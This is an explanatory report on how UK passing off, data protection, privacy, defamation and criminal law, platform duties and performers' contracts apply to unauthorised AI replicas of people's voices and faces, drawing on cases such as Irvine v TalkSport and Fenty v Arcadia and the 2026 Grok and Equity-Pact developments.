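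UK courts haven't yet applied passing off to an AI replica, but they have applied it to a doctored photograph. In 1999 the station Talk Radio promoted its Formula One coverage to potential advertisers with a leaflet showing Eddie Irvine, then a Ferrari driver, apparently listening to a radio with the station's logo on it. The station had bought the photograph lawfully, but it had replaced the mobile phone in his hand with the radio without asking him.

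Irvine won, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the station's appeal in *Irvine & Ors v TalkSport Ltd* (2003). The trial judge had required him to prove that he had a significant reputation at the time and that a "not insignificant" part of the market would wrongly think he had endorsed the station. He didn't have to be in the radio business or show that he had lost sales. The leaflet had gone to only 981 people. One of them, who worked for another Formula One team, had telephoned Irvine's manager to congratulate him on the deal.

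The trial judge awarded £2,000, or about £2 a leaflet. The appeal judges raised this to £25,000 because they accepted that Irvine wouldn't have endorsed the station for less. His four endorsement deals that year had been worth between about £35,000 and £125,000 each. Like a modern replica, the leaflet showed a real person doing something he had never done, and the legal test would probably be the same if AI had made it.

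### The Rihanna T-shirt

In 2012 the fashion chain Topshop sold about 12,000 T-shirts with a large picture of the singer Rihanna on the front. An independent photographer had taken the picture during one of her video shoots. He owned the copyright and had licensed the picture to Topshop, so she couldn't use copyright to stop the sales. About a week after they began, Topshop removed her name from its website, perhaps because the name was a registered trade mark for clothing, but it kept selling the shirts until August.

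Rihanna sued for passing off and won, but the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Fenty & Ors v Arcadia & Anr* (2015) confirmed that celebrities have no general right to control the use of their image, and she accepted this. Selling a shirt with a star's picture on it isn't passing off in itself, because many people just like the picture. In a case like hers, the claimant has to show that the product conveys "a lie" that affects buyers' decision to buy it.

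She succeeded because the picture looked like publicity for her latest album, with the same hairstyle and headscarf, and because Topshop had publicised its links with her. In 2010 it ran a competition to win a shopping appointment with her, which drew more than 1,300 entries in four days, and shortly before the shirts went on sale it tweeted that she was in its Oxford Circus store. The trial judge had no evidence that any customer had been confused, but found that many fans would buy the shirt because they thought she had approved it.

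One of the appeal judges, Lord Justice Underhill, called the case "close to the borderline". He didn't think either the picture or the link with Topshop would have been enough on its own. A shop with no connection to Rihanna might well have won if it had sold a shirt with an ordinary snapshot of her.

Drake and The Weeknd probably have a stronger case than Rihanna did. Both are famous, and a listener who thinks a song is by Drake is mistaken about the product itself, whereas Topshop's customers were mistaken only about who had approved the shirt. The mistake is also likely to affect what people listen to, since many choose a song because of the singer. They could argue that the fake took streams from their own records and weakened their control over their reputations. But listeners who came looking for the "fake Drake" song were not deceived.

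### Why passing off favours the famous

Someone without a public reputation usually fails at the first step. In *Sutherland v V2 Music Ltd*, a 2002 case about the name of a little-known funk band, the judge said that the law protects the goodwill of small businesses as well as large ones. But he added that a name known to too few people can't support a claim, though there is no fixed minimum.

The actor Stephen Fry is easily famous enough to claim for passing off. Viewers of the documentary that used an AI clone of his voice could recognise it and assume he had taken the job. If the film-makers had cloned a little-known audiobook narrator, few viewers would have recognised the voice, so they could hardly have been misled about it, though the narrator might still have lost the work. Griffin Law's *Artificial Intelligence “Stealing” Artists’ Voices* argues that passing off is likely to be the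 strongest claim for voice actors, because their voice is the service they sell. That is true of Fry, but the claim is less useful to the many actors whose voices people know without knowing their names.

The woman whose holiday photograph a gym used in an advertisement has no claim in passing off unless she has a business reputation to protect. The head teacher usually has no claim either, because the parents who share the clip aren't selling anything as hers, even though it may badly damage her reputation.

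Celebrities also find it easier to prove the rest of the claim. Irvine could point to his other deals to show what his endorsement was worth, while a person who has never sold one has no usual fee. RPC's *Court of Appeal confirms Rihanna's image protected* suggests that the claim is most likely to help people who already have their own merchandise or a previous connection with the defendant. Celebrities are also more likely to be able to afford a claim. TalkSport had to contribute to costs of £250,000, ten times Irvine's damages, according to Osborne Clarke's *Eddie appeals 2000 award for image use*.

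Even a celebrity can't be sure of winning a claim over the use of their image. Withers' *No permission no endorsements* considers how the singer Dua Lipa's American claim against Samsung, over her photograph on television packaging, would fare in England. The firm thinks she would have a good case, but that the result would depend on whether the court believed enough consumers had been misled.

In German law, the claim doesn't depend on whether people were misled. In August 2025 the voice actor Manfred Lehmann won a case in Munich against a YouTuber who had used an AI voice very like his in two videos. CMS's *Lehmann v. YouTube* (2026) records that he relied on a personality right in his own voice. He might have had an argument in England too, because some viewers had assumed that he voiced the videos, but he would also have had to prove goodwill and damage.

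### How an honest label could defeat the claim

The UK government's two promises, on labels and on replicas, could work against each other here. Passing off requires a misrepresentation, and the March report says it is unclear whether an unauthorised song labelled as AI-generated would involve one. If the listing for "Heart on My Sleeve" had said clearly that software made the vocals and that Drake had no part in the song, people who read it would not have been deceived. But the imitation would have been just as close, and the song could still have competed with his records.

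By the same logic, the order against Topshop allowed the company to keep selling the T-shirt if it clearly told buyers that Rihanna hadn't approved it.

A label that says only "AI-generated" might not be enough, though. Musicians can use replicas of their own voices to make new songs, so a listener might believe that AI made the vocals and still assume that Drake had agreed. Similarly, the man who telephoned Irvine's manager thought the picture was so obviously "tampered or set-up" that there must have been a deal. The station argued that people would realise the picture was doctored, but the trial judge didn't see how that would make any significant difference.

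A court would probably also ask how many people noticed the label. Participants in the experiments on labels often missed or forgot them, and copies of a song can lose them as they spread. A prominent label would still make a passing off claim harder to win. The AI Labelling Taskforce could recommend that labels on replicas also state whether the person imitated gave permission. That would tell listeners more, but a label stating that the person hadn't given permission would weaken the claim further. Only a right that doesn't depend on deception would let Drake stop a song labelled as made without his permission.

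### Thousands of clones and few cases

Record companies mostly deal with voice clones by asking streaming services to remove them. Warner Music Group and Sony Music told the consultation that several thousand unauthorised clones of their artists' voices had appeared on these services in recent years. They had sent takedown notices, with mixed success.

This is useful evidence that the problem goes well beyond one song, but it comes from companies with an interest in stronger rights, and the March report doesn't give a success rate or explain why some notices failed. Some probably failed because a notice usually has to identify a right that the upload infringes, and a cloned voice singing a new song may not infringe copyright. Registered trade marks can help with takedown procedures, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out, but mainly when the uploader uses the artist's name. Removal can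 also come too late, as it did for "Heart on My Sleeve".

No UK court appears to have decided an intellectual property claim by someone whose voice or face was copied with AI. Harbottle & Lewis described such claims as untested shortly before the March report, and the main developments since then have been outside intellectual property law. According to Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI*, the first UK claim against an AI company over deepfakes was filed in 2026 against xAI, the maker of Grok, and relies on data protection and privacy law.

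### Whether better enforcement would be enough

Film and television producers and technology companies generally told the consultation that existing law gives people enough control over their voice and image, if they can enforce it properly. They worried that new rights would have unintended effects. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American studios, warned that even a narrow law "risks inadvertently chilling the fundamental right to freedom of expression", including parody. Pact wanted AI developers to be more open about their training data, rather than new rights.

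The concern that a new right could restrict parody is reasonable. Passing off allows a comedian's impression of a politician because the audience knows who is speaking, but a badly drafted right might not allow it. Producers also have a commercial interest in keeping the present law, which often gives them the rights in the recordings and lets them use a performer's likeness more freely.

The performers' union, Equity, partly agrees about enforcement. In its Megaphone UK petition, *Protect Performers*, it says enforcement of copyright, intellectual property and data protection law is "completely lacking", but it also wants new personality rights. In late November 2026, actors including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman also demanded urgent action on AI deepfakes, The A.V. Club reported in *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*.

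Better enforcement would help those who already have a good claim. A cheaper and faster procedure might have suited Fry, for example, and quicker takedowns would help record labels when a clone contains part of a real record. But better enforcement wouldn't help the unknown narrator, who has no goodwill, or a singer whose performers' rights don't cover a new performance. In March, the UK government also accepted that existing protections don't cover all the risks, and that passing off is less accessible to lesser-known artists and the public.

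The lack of court cases could mean that few people suffer enough harm to sue, or that those who do have weak claims and can't afford the risk. Some technology companies suggested that the government should first study the claims and complaints people already make under existing laws. That would be worthwhile, but a study of complaints alone would miss people who took legal advice and learned they had no claim.

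## What data protection, privacy and criminal law add

The little-known narrator and the woman in the gym's advertisement can't use passing off, because neither has a public reputation to protect, but several other areas of law don't require one. Data protection covers every identifiable living person, and privacy or defamation claims can help in some cases. Criminal law covers fraud and, since 2024, a growing number of offences involving sexual deepfakes.

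### When a voice or face is personal data

Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, personal data is any information about an identifiable living person. A photograph of a woman's face or a recording of her voice qualifies if someone can identify her from it, either alone or combined with other information. Personal data can be public or even false, so a clone of her voice reading words she never said can also qualify.

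A company that clones a narrator's voice for an advert uses her data when it collects recordings of her, uses software to build a model of her voice, and broadcasts the result. Even if no listener recognises her, the company knows whose recordings it used. It needs a lawful basis for all this, which in practice means her consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs her own interests. It also has to treat her fairly and tell her what it is doing. A company that secretly copied her voice to avoid paying her would find that hard to justify.

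Data protection law doesn't protect the dead, so Peter Cushing's estate couldn't have used it. It also doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, such as a boy cloning his sister's voice for a joke at home, but it would usually apply if he posted the clone publicly. Journalists and artists are exempt from many of the rules if they reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest and that following the rules would be incompatible with their work. A synthetic voice blended from thousands of speakers isn't personal data if it doesn't resemble anyone identifiable.

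### Objection, erasure and compensation

The woman whose holiday photograph appeared in the gym's advertisement could start by objecting to its use. If the gym relies on its legitimate interests to justify using the picture, it has to stop unless it can prove compelling reasons that override her interests. It normally has a month to reply. If it relies on her consent instead, she can withdraw that consent.

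She can also ask the gym to erase the picture if it used it unlawfully, if she has withdrawn her consent or if her objection succeeds. The gym can refuse if it needs the picture to exercise freedom of expression, but that would be a weak argument for an advert. If it has published the picture, it must take reasonable steps to tell other organisations using it that she wants it erased, but it can't recall copies that strangers have saved. Someone whose voice has been cloned would want the company to delete the model of her voice as well as the advert. Deleting the model is simple if it contains only her voice, and much harder if a developer trained a general model on thousands of people's voices.

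To get compensation under data protection law, a narrator would have to show that the breach caused her financial loss or distress. This makes the claim less valuable than passing off, where the judges awarded Eddie Irvine the fee he would have accepted for an endorsement. To claim for lost work, the narrator would have to show that the company would otherwise have hired her. If it would have chosen a cheaper actor, it could argue that she suffered only distress and no financial loss.

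### Biometric rules

The UK GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data, which comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and can uniquely identify them. A bank creates such data when it turns a customer's voice into a numerical voiceprint to check who is calling. It then needs a special justification, such as the customer's explicit consent.

These stricter rules apply only when the purpose is to identify someone. An ordinary photograph or recording doesn't trigger them on its own. Voice-cloning software may turn a voice into numbers that could identify the speaker, but an advertiser uses them to imitate the voice. The stricter rules therefore probably don't cover most replicas, although the ordinary rules still do.

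### Why performers say the law is poorly enforced

Some respondents to the copyright consultation thought data protection law should already give people a remedy when their voice or likeness is used without permission, but found it hard to enforce. The UK government quotes the actors' union Equity, which said the law "is not being properly enforced through the courts". The British Equity Collecting Society, which represents film and television performers, said the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, needed to be "adequately resourced" to act on breaches.

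Both organisations represent performers, and Equity also wants new rights, so they have an interest in showing that the present law fails. But the way the law works gives their complaint some support. The ICO can investigate companies, order them to change and fine them, but it can't award compensation. Anyone who wants compensation has to sue, and few lawyers would take a claim worth a few hundred pounds. The person also has to find out who made the replica, and the company may be abroad.

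Representatives of creators and production companies told officials that some sectors use the GDPR against replicas, but that hardly anyone uses passing off, defamation or online safety law. The ICO, which regulates data protection, told the consultation that "a combination of different approaches may need to be considered", so it doesn't seem to regard data protection law as sufficient on its own.

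The ICO has had some success with AI companies without going to court. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that ten leading firms had committed to improvements after the regulator called for evidence. These commitments may reduce misuse of the firms' own systems, but they won't help the narrator find a small advertiser that has already copied her voice.

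### Misuse of private information

A claim for misuse of private information depends on whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If so, the court weighs their privacy against the other side's freedom of expression. The model Naomi Campbell won the leading case in 2004 after the *Daily Mirror* published details of her treatment for drug addiction, with photographs of her outside a meeting. The judges said they would have treated a picture of her going about her business in the street differently.

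False information can be private too, so a faked sexual video or a faked conversation about someone's illness could support a privacy claim. An advert that uses a cloned voice to praise a product reveals nothing private about the person whose voice was cloned. That person might still have a claim if the advertiser had built the clone from private voice messages, but the complaint would then mainly concern the messages.

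### Defamation

Defamation law protects a person's reputation against false statements, including those made through a faked video. Claimants in England and Wales have to show that publication caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, and they normally have a year to sue. The head teacher in the faked clip could have a good claim, because parents who believe she insulted their children may want her dismissed.

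Defamation claims over adverts are harder, because appearing to sell something rarely damages a person's reputation. In 1931 the House of Lords accepted that a chocolate advert could defame the amateur golfer Cyril Tolley by drawing him with the product, because people might think he had taken money and so broken the rules of amateur sport. A modern equivalent might be an advert for meat that uses a clone of a vegan campaigner's voice. Without a fact that makes the endorsement discreditable, an inoffensive advert probably wouldn't cause serious harm to reputation.

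Labelling a picture as fake can also defeat a defamation claim. Two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued the *News of the World* over pictures that showed their faces on the bodies of people having sex. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had created the pictures without the actors' consent. Although the pictures humiliated the actors, defamation law concerns what other people believe, and the House of Lords ruled against them in 1995 because an ordinary reader of the whole article would have known that the pictures were fake.

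### Fraud

Someone who clones a man's voice and telephones his grandmother to ask for money commits fraud. The crime requires a dishonest false representation and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, in money or other property. The call is fraud even if the grandmother doesn't pay, but not if the caller only wanted to frighten her.

Fraud law also does little for the man whose voice the caller copied, because the grandmother was the intended victim and the police and prosecutors usually decide whether to pursue the case. An advertiser that dishonestly used a clone to suggest an endorsement could in principle be guilty of fraud, but the police are unlikely to prioritise an advert for a real product that works.

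### The offences on sexual deepfakes

Since January 2024 it has been a crime in England and Wales to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, as amended, covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" the person, so it includes deepfakes. These offences did not cover making such an image without sharing it or threatening to share it.

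The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* closed that gap by making it a crime to create such an image of an adult or ask for one. Asking is an offence even if nobody makes the image or the person asked is abroad. Parliament passed the Act in June 2025, but these offences took effect only on 6 February 2026. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the timing to the controversy over Grok.

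The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* then made it an offence to make or supply tools for producing these images, often called nudification tools.

| Conduct, without consent | Maximum prison term | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image | 6 months, or 2 years if the aim was distress or sexual gratification | 31 January 2024 |
| Threatening to share one | 2 years | 31 January 2024 |
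| Creating a fake intimate image of an adult | 6 months | 6 February 2026 |
| Asking for one | 6 months | 6 February 2026 |
| Making or supplying a tool for creating them | 3 years | 29 June 2026 |

The offence on nudification tools applies if a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied for that purpose. An app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs clearly qualifies. A general image generator that some users misuse is a harder case, because its maker could argue that nobody would reasonably see it as a nudification tool. The maker would also have a defence if it proved that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent such images, which gives companies a reason to build in safeguards.

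Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains that courts can order a convicted offender to delete the images, and that breaking the order is a crime. Separate, older laws cover sexual images of children, including fake ones.

The creation offences don't apply throughout the UK. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found in August that Scotland and Northern Ireland had consulted on similar offences but not yet introduced them. A committee of the Scottish Parliament has since opened an inquiry, according to Scottish Legal News' *Criminal Justice Committee launches inquiry into deepfakes*.

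Victims also depend on the police to enforce these laws. In October 2026 campaigners and lawyers made a formal complaint about how forces in England and Wales investigate image-based abuse. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* draws on police data and the testimony of more than 100 survivors, and argues that police failings are systemic. People who had a bad experience are more likely to contact a campaign, so the testimony can't show how common such failings are.

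### Platform duties and the dispute over Grok

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to protect people in the UK from illegal content. Platforms must also act in advance to keep the most serious kinds, including illegally shared intimate images, from appearing. Ofcom, the regulator, judges whether a platform has taken appropriate steps. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

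The first major test involving AI images began at the end of 2025, when people used Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs posted online. According to Computer Weekly, AI Forensics, a group that investigates algorithms, studied images from the week beginning 25 December and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81% showed people presenting as women. "Minimal attire" may be broader than the legal definition of an intimate image, so the 53% figure doesn't show how many of the images would now be criminal.

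Ofcom contacted X in early January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Simmons & Simmons, *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). The function was later removed, but Ofcom still had to decide whether X had broken the law. It must first gather evidence, then issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. When Ofcom answered a freedom of information request, it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI (Ofcom, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in mid-October.

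The investigation is into X, the platform where the images spread. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* notes that Ofcom couldn't investigate xAI, Grok's maker. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that makes a picture for one user in private may be neither. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new power for the technology secretary to bring such chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Ministers must make regulations before any chatbot has duties under that power.

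The 2026 Act also includes a duty on platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Company executives could face prison if they ignored an order from Ofcom to remove one. Ministers can start sections of the Act on different dates, so the duty didn't take effect automatically when the Act passed. In September Ofcom separately warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

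In January, ministers announced plans to also make the creation and request offences "priority" offences, according to Hanson and Levitt (2026), *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. Platforms would then have to act in advance against these offences as well.

A private claim could settle whether the AI company itself is responsible. In June the Labour MP Jess Asato announced that she was suing xAI over fake sexualised images of her, as Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026) reported. Asato wants xAI to delete the images, and has also asked for an order requiring it to build permanent safeguards into the system, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). Such an order would go further than erasure, which removes an image only after someone has made it. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned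 Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) described the case in late October as a test of how UK privacy law applies to AI systems.

Some respondents to the consultation argued that users should be liable for unauthorised replicas, rather than the developers whose tools they use. This argument has some force, because the user chooses the victim and writes the prompt. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a different view in September. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it said that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm, and that the law did too little about those who build AI systems. For images like Asato's, the committee has the stronger practical argument, because it is difficult to find thousands of anonymous users, while one company can block the same request for all of them.

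### The call for evidence of 2 December 2026

The government is now considering images that are abusive but not intimate. On 2 December it opened an eight-week call for evidence, which should run until late January 2027. Examples in the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) include using AI to alter a woman's photograph and posting it with derogatory comments, or secretly filming women with smart glasses to shame them online.

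The ministry's exercise covers real, altered and synthetic images of women and girls used to degrade, threaten, exploit or otherwise harm them. An AI picture of a fully dressed councillor on a dog's lead could therefore be relevant, even though it would probably fall outside the intimate-image offences. The ministry wants to know how common such abuse is and whether the law needs to change, but it hasn't proposed a new offence. The End Violence Against Women Coalition, a campaign group, welcomed the exercise and asked for it to consider victims' ability to sue as well as criminal law.

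Even if the call led to a new law, that law might not help most people whose voices have been cloned, because the call concerns only images of women and girls. It does not cover, for example, a male narrator whose cloned voice appears in an advert.

### Why most non-sexual replicas fall outside the criminal law

The intimate-image offences apply only when an image shows something intimate, so they don't cover a faked video of a man resigning from his job, however convincing or damaging it is. They also don't cover sound, such as faked audio of a woman in a sexual conversation. The Australian state of New South Wales recently criminalised both intimate images and intimate audio, according to Bailie, and Parliament could also extend these offences to audio.

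Other offences cover some of the remaining cases, but each has its own condition. Harassment requires repeated conduct. Knowingly sending a false message is an offence if the sender intends it to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm to someone likely to see it. A parent who invented the head teacher clip to torment her might therefore be guilty, but might not be if they meant it as a joke. An advertiser who clones a voice to save money probably doesn't intend such harm.

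Platforms' duties under the Online Safety Act mostly concern content that is illegal or harmful to children. If a replica is neither, the Act usually doesn't require a platform to remove it, though the platform can do so under its own rules.

The government says this patchwork arose because realistic imitations used to be rare, and most either involved public figures or were serious enough for existing law to deal with, but cheap AI tools have changed that. The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly called AI law in general "patchy and confused".

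### Three cloned voices

Suppose a British company makes three radio adverts for a kettle. It copies one voice from a famous singer's interviews, one from a working voice actor's online samples, and one from a private individual's holiday videos. None of the three gave permission. The adverts use new scripts, don't name the speakers and don't mention AI.

| Claim | Famous singer | Voice actor with no public name | Private individual |
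|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off | Probably succeeds if listeners recognise her and assume she endorsed the kettle | Usually fails, because few listeners know whose voice it is | Fails, because she has no business reputation |
| Copyright and performers' rights | Fail against the new words; whoever owns the interviews may object to the copying | Fail against the new words; she may object to the copying if she kept her rights in the samples | Fail against the new words; she may own the copyright in videos she filmed herself |
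| Data protection | Good claim, including for a lost fee if she can prove one | Good claim, but she has to prove lost work or distress | Good claim, mainly for distress |
| Misuse of private information | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless the videos were private |
| Defamation | Fails, unless the advert seriously harms her reputation | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |
| Fraud | Possible prosecution if the company was dishonest, but no control over it | Unlikely | Unlikely |
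| Intimate-image offences | Don't apply | Don't apply | Don't apply |

The singer, the voice actor and the private individual all have a good argument under data protection law, and can ask the company to stop and to delete its copies. If it refuses, the singer can threaten a passing off claim worth her usual fee, which might be hundreds of thousands of pounds. If the actor normally charges £400 for a radio advert, her claim may be worth £400 plus something for distress, and only if she can show that she lost the job. The private individual has no fee to lose. A company could reasonably expect that neither the actor nor the private individual would sue.

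The government identified this gap in its March report, concluding that existing protections don't give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice or access to realistic remedies". For the singer, the main weakness is that her best claim depends on listeners being misled. For the other two, the only claim likely to succeed may cost more to bring than it would pay.

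## Consent through performers' contracts

No UK law specifically requires a producer to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica. For people who work in film, television, music and advertising, permission therefore depends mainly on their contracts. If a voice actor's legal claim against an advertiser might be worth only a few hundred pounds, she can do better by agreeing in advance what the advertiser may do with her voice. But according to the UK government, some creators told the copyright consultation that the replica clauses in their contracts were often unclear and gave them too little say, pay or information.

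### What a replica clause has to settle

Suppose a television producer wants to scan an actor so that it can put her face on a stunt double. In Sky News' *Actors vote for strike action over AI concerns* (2025), the actor Bertie Carvel describes how hundreds of cameras surround the performer and take thousands of images within seconds, enough to build a 3D computer model. The contract has to settle what happens to that model, and its terms could be narrow or broad.

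| What the clause settles | Narrow terms | Broad terms |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and recordings | This scan only | Any scan or recording of her |
| Production | This series | Anything the company makes |
| Time | Until the series is finished | For ever |
| Pay | A fee for each episode that uses the replica | Nothing beyond her original fee |
| Storage | The effects team, which then deletes the scan | Anyone the company chooses |
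| Later uses | Only if she agrees again | No further consent needed |

Under the broad terms, the company could scan her at 30 and cast the replica in a film when she is 60, without asking or paying her. Data protection law might not let her withdraw her permission, because the company could rely on the contract rather than her consent as its lawful basis for using the scan.

American agreements are one example of narrower terms. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas*, a guide from the US performers' union, explains that film and television producers must describe the intended use in reasonable detail and ask again before using the replica in another project or in a different way. The request must also stand out in the contract, for example in bold or capital letters.

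ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) describes a pay rule for adverts in which a replica does work the performer would otherwise have done in person. The performer gets at least 1.5 times the minimum session fee for each advert, plus the usual fees for the advert's use. If a British contract had the same rule and a minimum session fee of £400, the replica would cost at least £600. The advertiser would gain only if the replica saved it money on other things, such as travel or studio time.

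The American advertising contract also limits how advertisers can use the replica. Unless the original agreement allowed it, the advertiser needs further written consent to change the performer's hair colour, mouth movements or voice, or to show them nude. Without such a limit, an actor who agreed to appear in an advert could find her replica speaking lines she would have refused.

Storage matters because a scan can outlast the company that made it. SAG-AFTRA tells its members that if a company goes bankrupt and sells its replicas, its obligations pass to the buyer. In English law, a buyer doesn't automatically take on the seller's promises, so a British actor would want her contract to require the company to delete the scan or to bind any buyer to the same terms.

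### Contracts signed before generative AI

Suppose another actor made a film in 1998 and assigned all her rights in the performance to the producer, in every medium then known or later invented. The producer now wants to make a sequel with an AI replica of her. It could argue that a contract covering future inventions covers generative AI, and that it can copy the old recordings to build the replica because it owns the rights in them. The new scenes would contain no recording of her, so they wouldn't infringe any performers' rights she had kept. On this reading, the producer doesn't need to ask her. The film-makers' barrister made a similar argument about Peter Cushing's contract for the first *Star Wars* film.

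The actor could reply that she sold the rights in one performance. A phrase like "every medium" covers new ways of showing that performance, such as streaming, but not a performance she never gave. Her fee in 1998 was for a few weeks' work, and neither side could have priced a replica that might replace her in later films.

English courts ask what a reasonable person who knew the background would have understood the contract to mean when the parties signed it. This test favours the actor if the contract only lists media, but not if it also allows the producer to simulate her likeness or use it in sequels, because judges don't usually rescue people from a bad bargain. No UK court appears to have decided how such a contract applies to an AI replica. Even if the producer won on this point, it would have to comply with data protection law while the actor was alive.

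Equity told the consultation it was worried that companies could rely on old contracts with unfavourable terms to use new technology. Some industry representatives in the government's technical working group on support for creatives said this was already happening, and that companies often took images and voices from work done under older contracts. The March report doesn't show how often this happens, and few outsiders see these contracts.

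### What producers and performers can gain

Replicas made with consent can benefit both performers and studios. The government's main example is *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny*, in which the studio made Harrison Ford look younger to tell the story more convincingly. Studios can also generate a large crowd, include an actor who has died, or dub a film into another language in the original actor's voice. These techniques can save money or produce scenes that would otherwise be impossible or far too expensive.

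Performers can use digital replicas to earn money from work they couldn't do in person. A musician could license a replica of her voice for new songs, and an actor could appear in an advert while filming abroad. Replicas can also spare actors dangerous stunts, heavy make-up and long journeys.

Representatives of creators and producers told officials that replicas offer commercial opportunities particularly to famous actors, models and musicians. Extras have much less to gain, and they may lose work. If a production scans 50 people and copies them to fill a stadium, it may not hire the other 450 it would once have needed. Production companies questioned whether replicas always displace jobs, and they have a point, because some productions could never have afforded 500 extras. But the government accepts that performers often lose out when replicas replace them. Its discussion of these effects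 gives examples but no figures, so it doesn't show whether performers as a group gain or lose.

### Equity's ballot on digital scanning

Few performers can negotiate all these terms on their own. In film and television, Equity negotiates agreements on minimum terms with Pact, the producers' trade body. Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, says 90% of film and television is made under these agreements, according to Screen Daily. Equity and Pact last updated them in 2021, before generative AI was widely known.

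By December 2025, after 18 months of negotiations, they had made progress on replicas but disagreed about training. Equity wanted producers to get performers' informed consent before anyone used their recorded performances or scans to train AI. Training is a separate issue from replicas because a system trained on thousands of performances can generate a character who doesn't look or sound like any one of the performers.

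Equity then balloted the members who had worked under the agreements since 2021. Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV* records that the union asked if they were ready to refuse digital scans on set to win adequate AI protections. Turnout was 75.1%, and 99.6% of those who voted said yes. About 7,700 members were eligible, so roughly 5,800 voted and about two dozen said no.

The ballot was indicative, so it didn't commit anyone to refuse a scan or legally protect those who did. Equity would have needed a formal postal ballot on industrial action to secure that protection. Members risked nothing by voting yes, and doing so strengthened their union's position, so the result is good evidence of how they felt but weaker evidence of how many would have risked a job by refusing.

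Pact replied that most productions don't scan their cast. It said that those with special effects had done so since long before generative AI, mostly for editing, and told performers when and why. It had offered terms in line with those in other countries, while Equity wanted "future-facing protections" that went further. Pact argued that such terms were hard to agree when the future was so uncertain. That is a reasonable objection to detailed rules, but the uncertainty is also why performers don't want to permit uses that nobody can yet describe.

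### The agreement of November 2026

The Morning Star reported that Pact later made an improved offer with new wording on AI, and that Equity returned to the talks but kept the option of a formal ballot. In June 2026 SAG-AFTRA members approved a new American contract. Fleming said there was now "a clear global minimum standard" on scanning, consent, data security, pay and a preference for human performers, according to The Canary (2026). The same month, Equity announced that its members had approved a separate agreement for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. The agreement requires producers to get performers' informed consent before digitally recreating them or reusing their performances.

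Equity and Pact reached a deal in November. Creamer (2026) reported in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* that it covers featured artists and stunt performers, and that almost 8,000 Equity members could vote on it between 16 and 30 November. The union recommended a yes vote but doesn't appear to have announced the result yet. If members accepted the deal, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

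Equity's public summary confirms that the deal protects digital likenesses but doesn't give the detailed terms. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) repeats these from a report in The Guardian:

- Producers need a performer's permission for each project and have to pay for using the replica.
- Only people with a legitimate business need can have access to it.
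- Producers can't use a replica during a strike if that use requires the performer's consent.

Requiring permission for each project rules out what Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) calls "blanket consent". The producer of the detective series couldn't put the actor's replica in an unrelated film without asking her again. The rule on strikes doesn't apply to uses that the agreement allows without consent.

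The deal doesn't explicitly protect performers against the use of their work to train AI, which had been the main sticking point a year earlier. An actor could therefore refuse to let a producer replicate her but have no clear right under the agreement to stop the producer from training AI on her performances. Members had to accept or reject the whole package, which includes a 24% rise in minimum pay for the biggest films and 9% for television, so a yes vote wouldn't necessarily mean they were satisfied with the terms on AI.

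The deal also leaves out many of the people most exposed to cloning. It covers film and television, so it doesn't help audiobook narrators or voice actors in radio adverts. Extras may not benefit either, although digital crowds replace them more directly than they replace stars.

### When refusing means losing the job

A performer may have little choice about signing a replica clause, even a clear and specific one. Carvel, who is active in Equity and was speaking in support of its campaign, told Sky News that he felt uncomfortable about being scanned but that producers would say "unless you do this, we won't give you the job". A newcomer would probably find it harder to refuse than an award-winning actor like Carvel, since the producer can easily hire someone else.

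Even a strong union agreement may not change this. In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the American union SAG-AFTRA accepts that producers can still refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a scan. Its members gained advance notice, so they can decide before taking the job instead of facing a sudden demand on set. This is an improvement, but it helps most if the performer can afford to turn the job down.

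The problem is greater for children. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people in the UK signed an open letter in June 2026 against AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts. A nine-year-old can't judge what a clone of her voice might be used for when she is 30, and her parents may worry that she will lose the part if they object.

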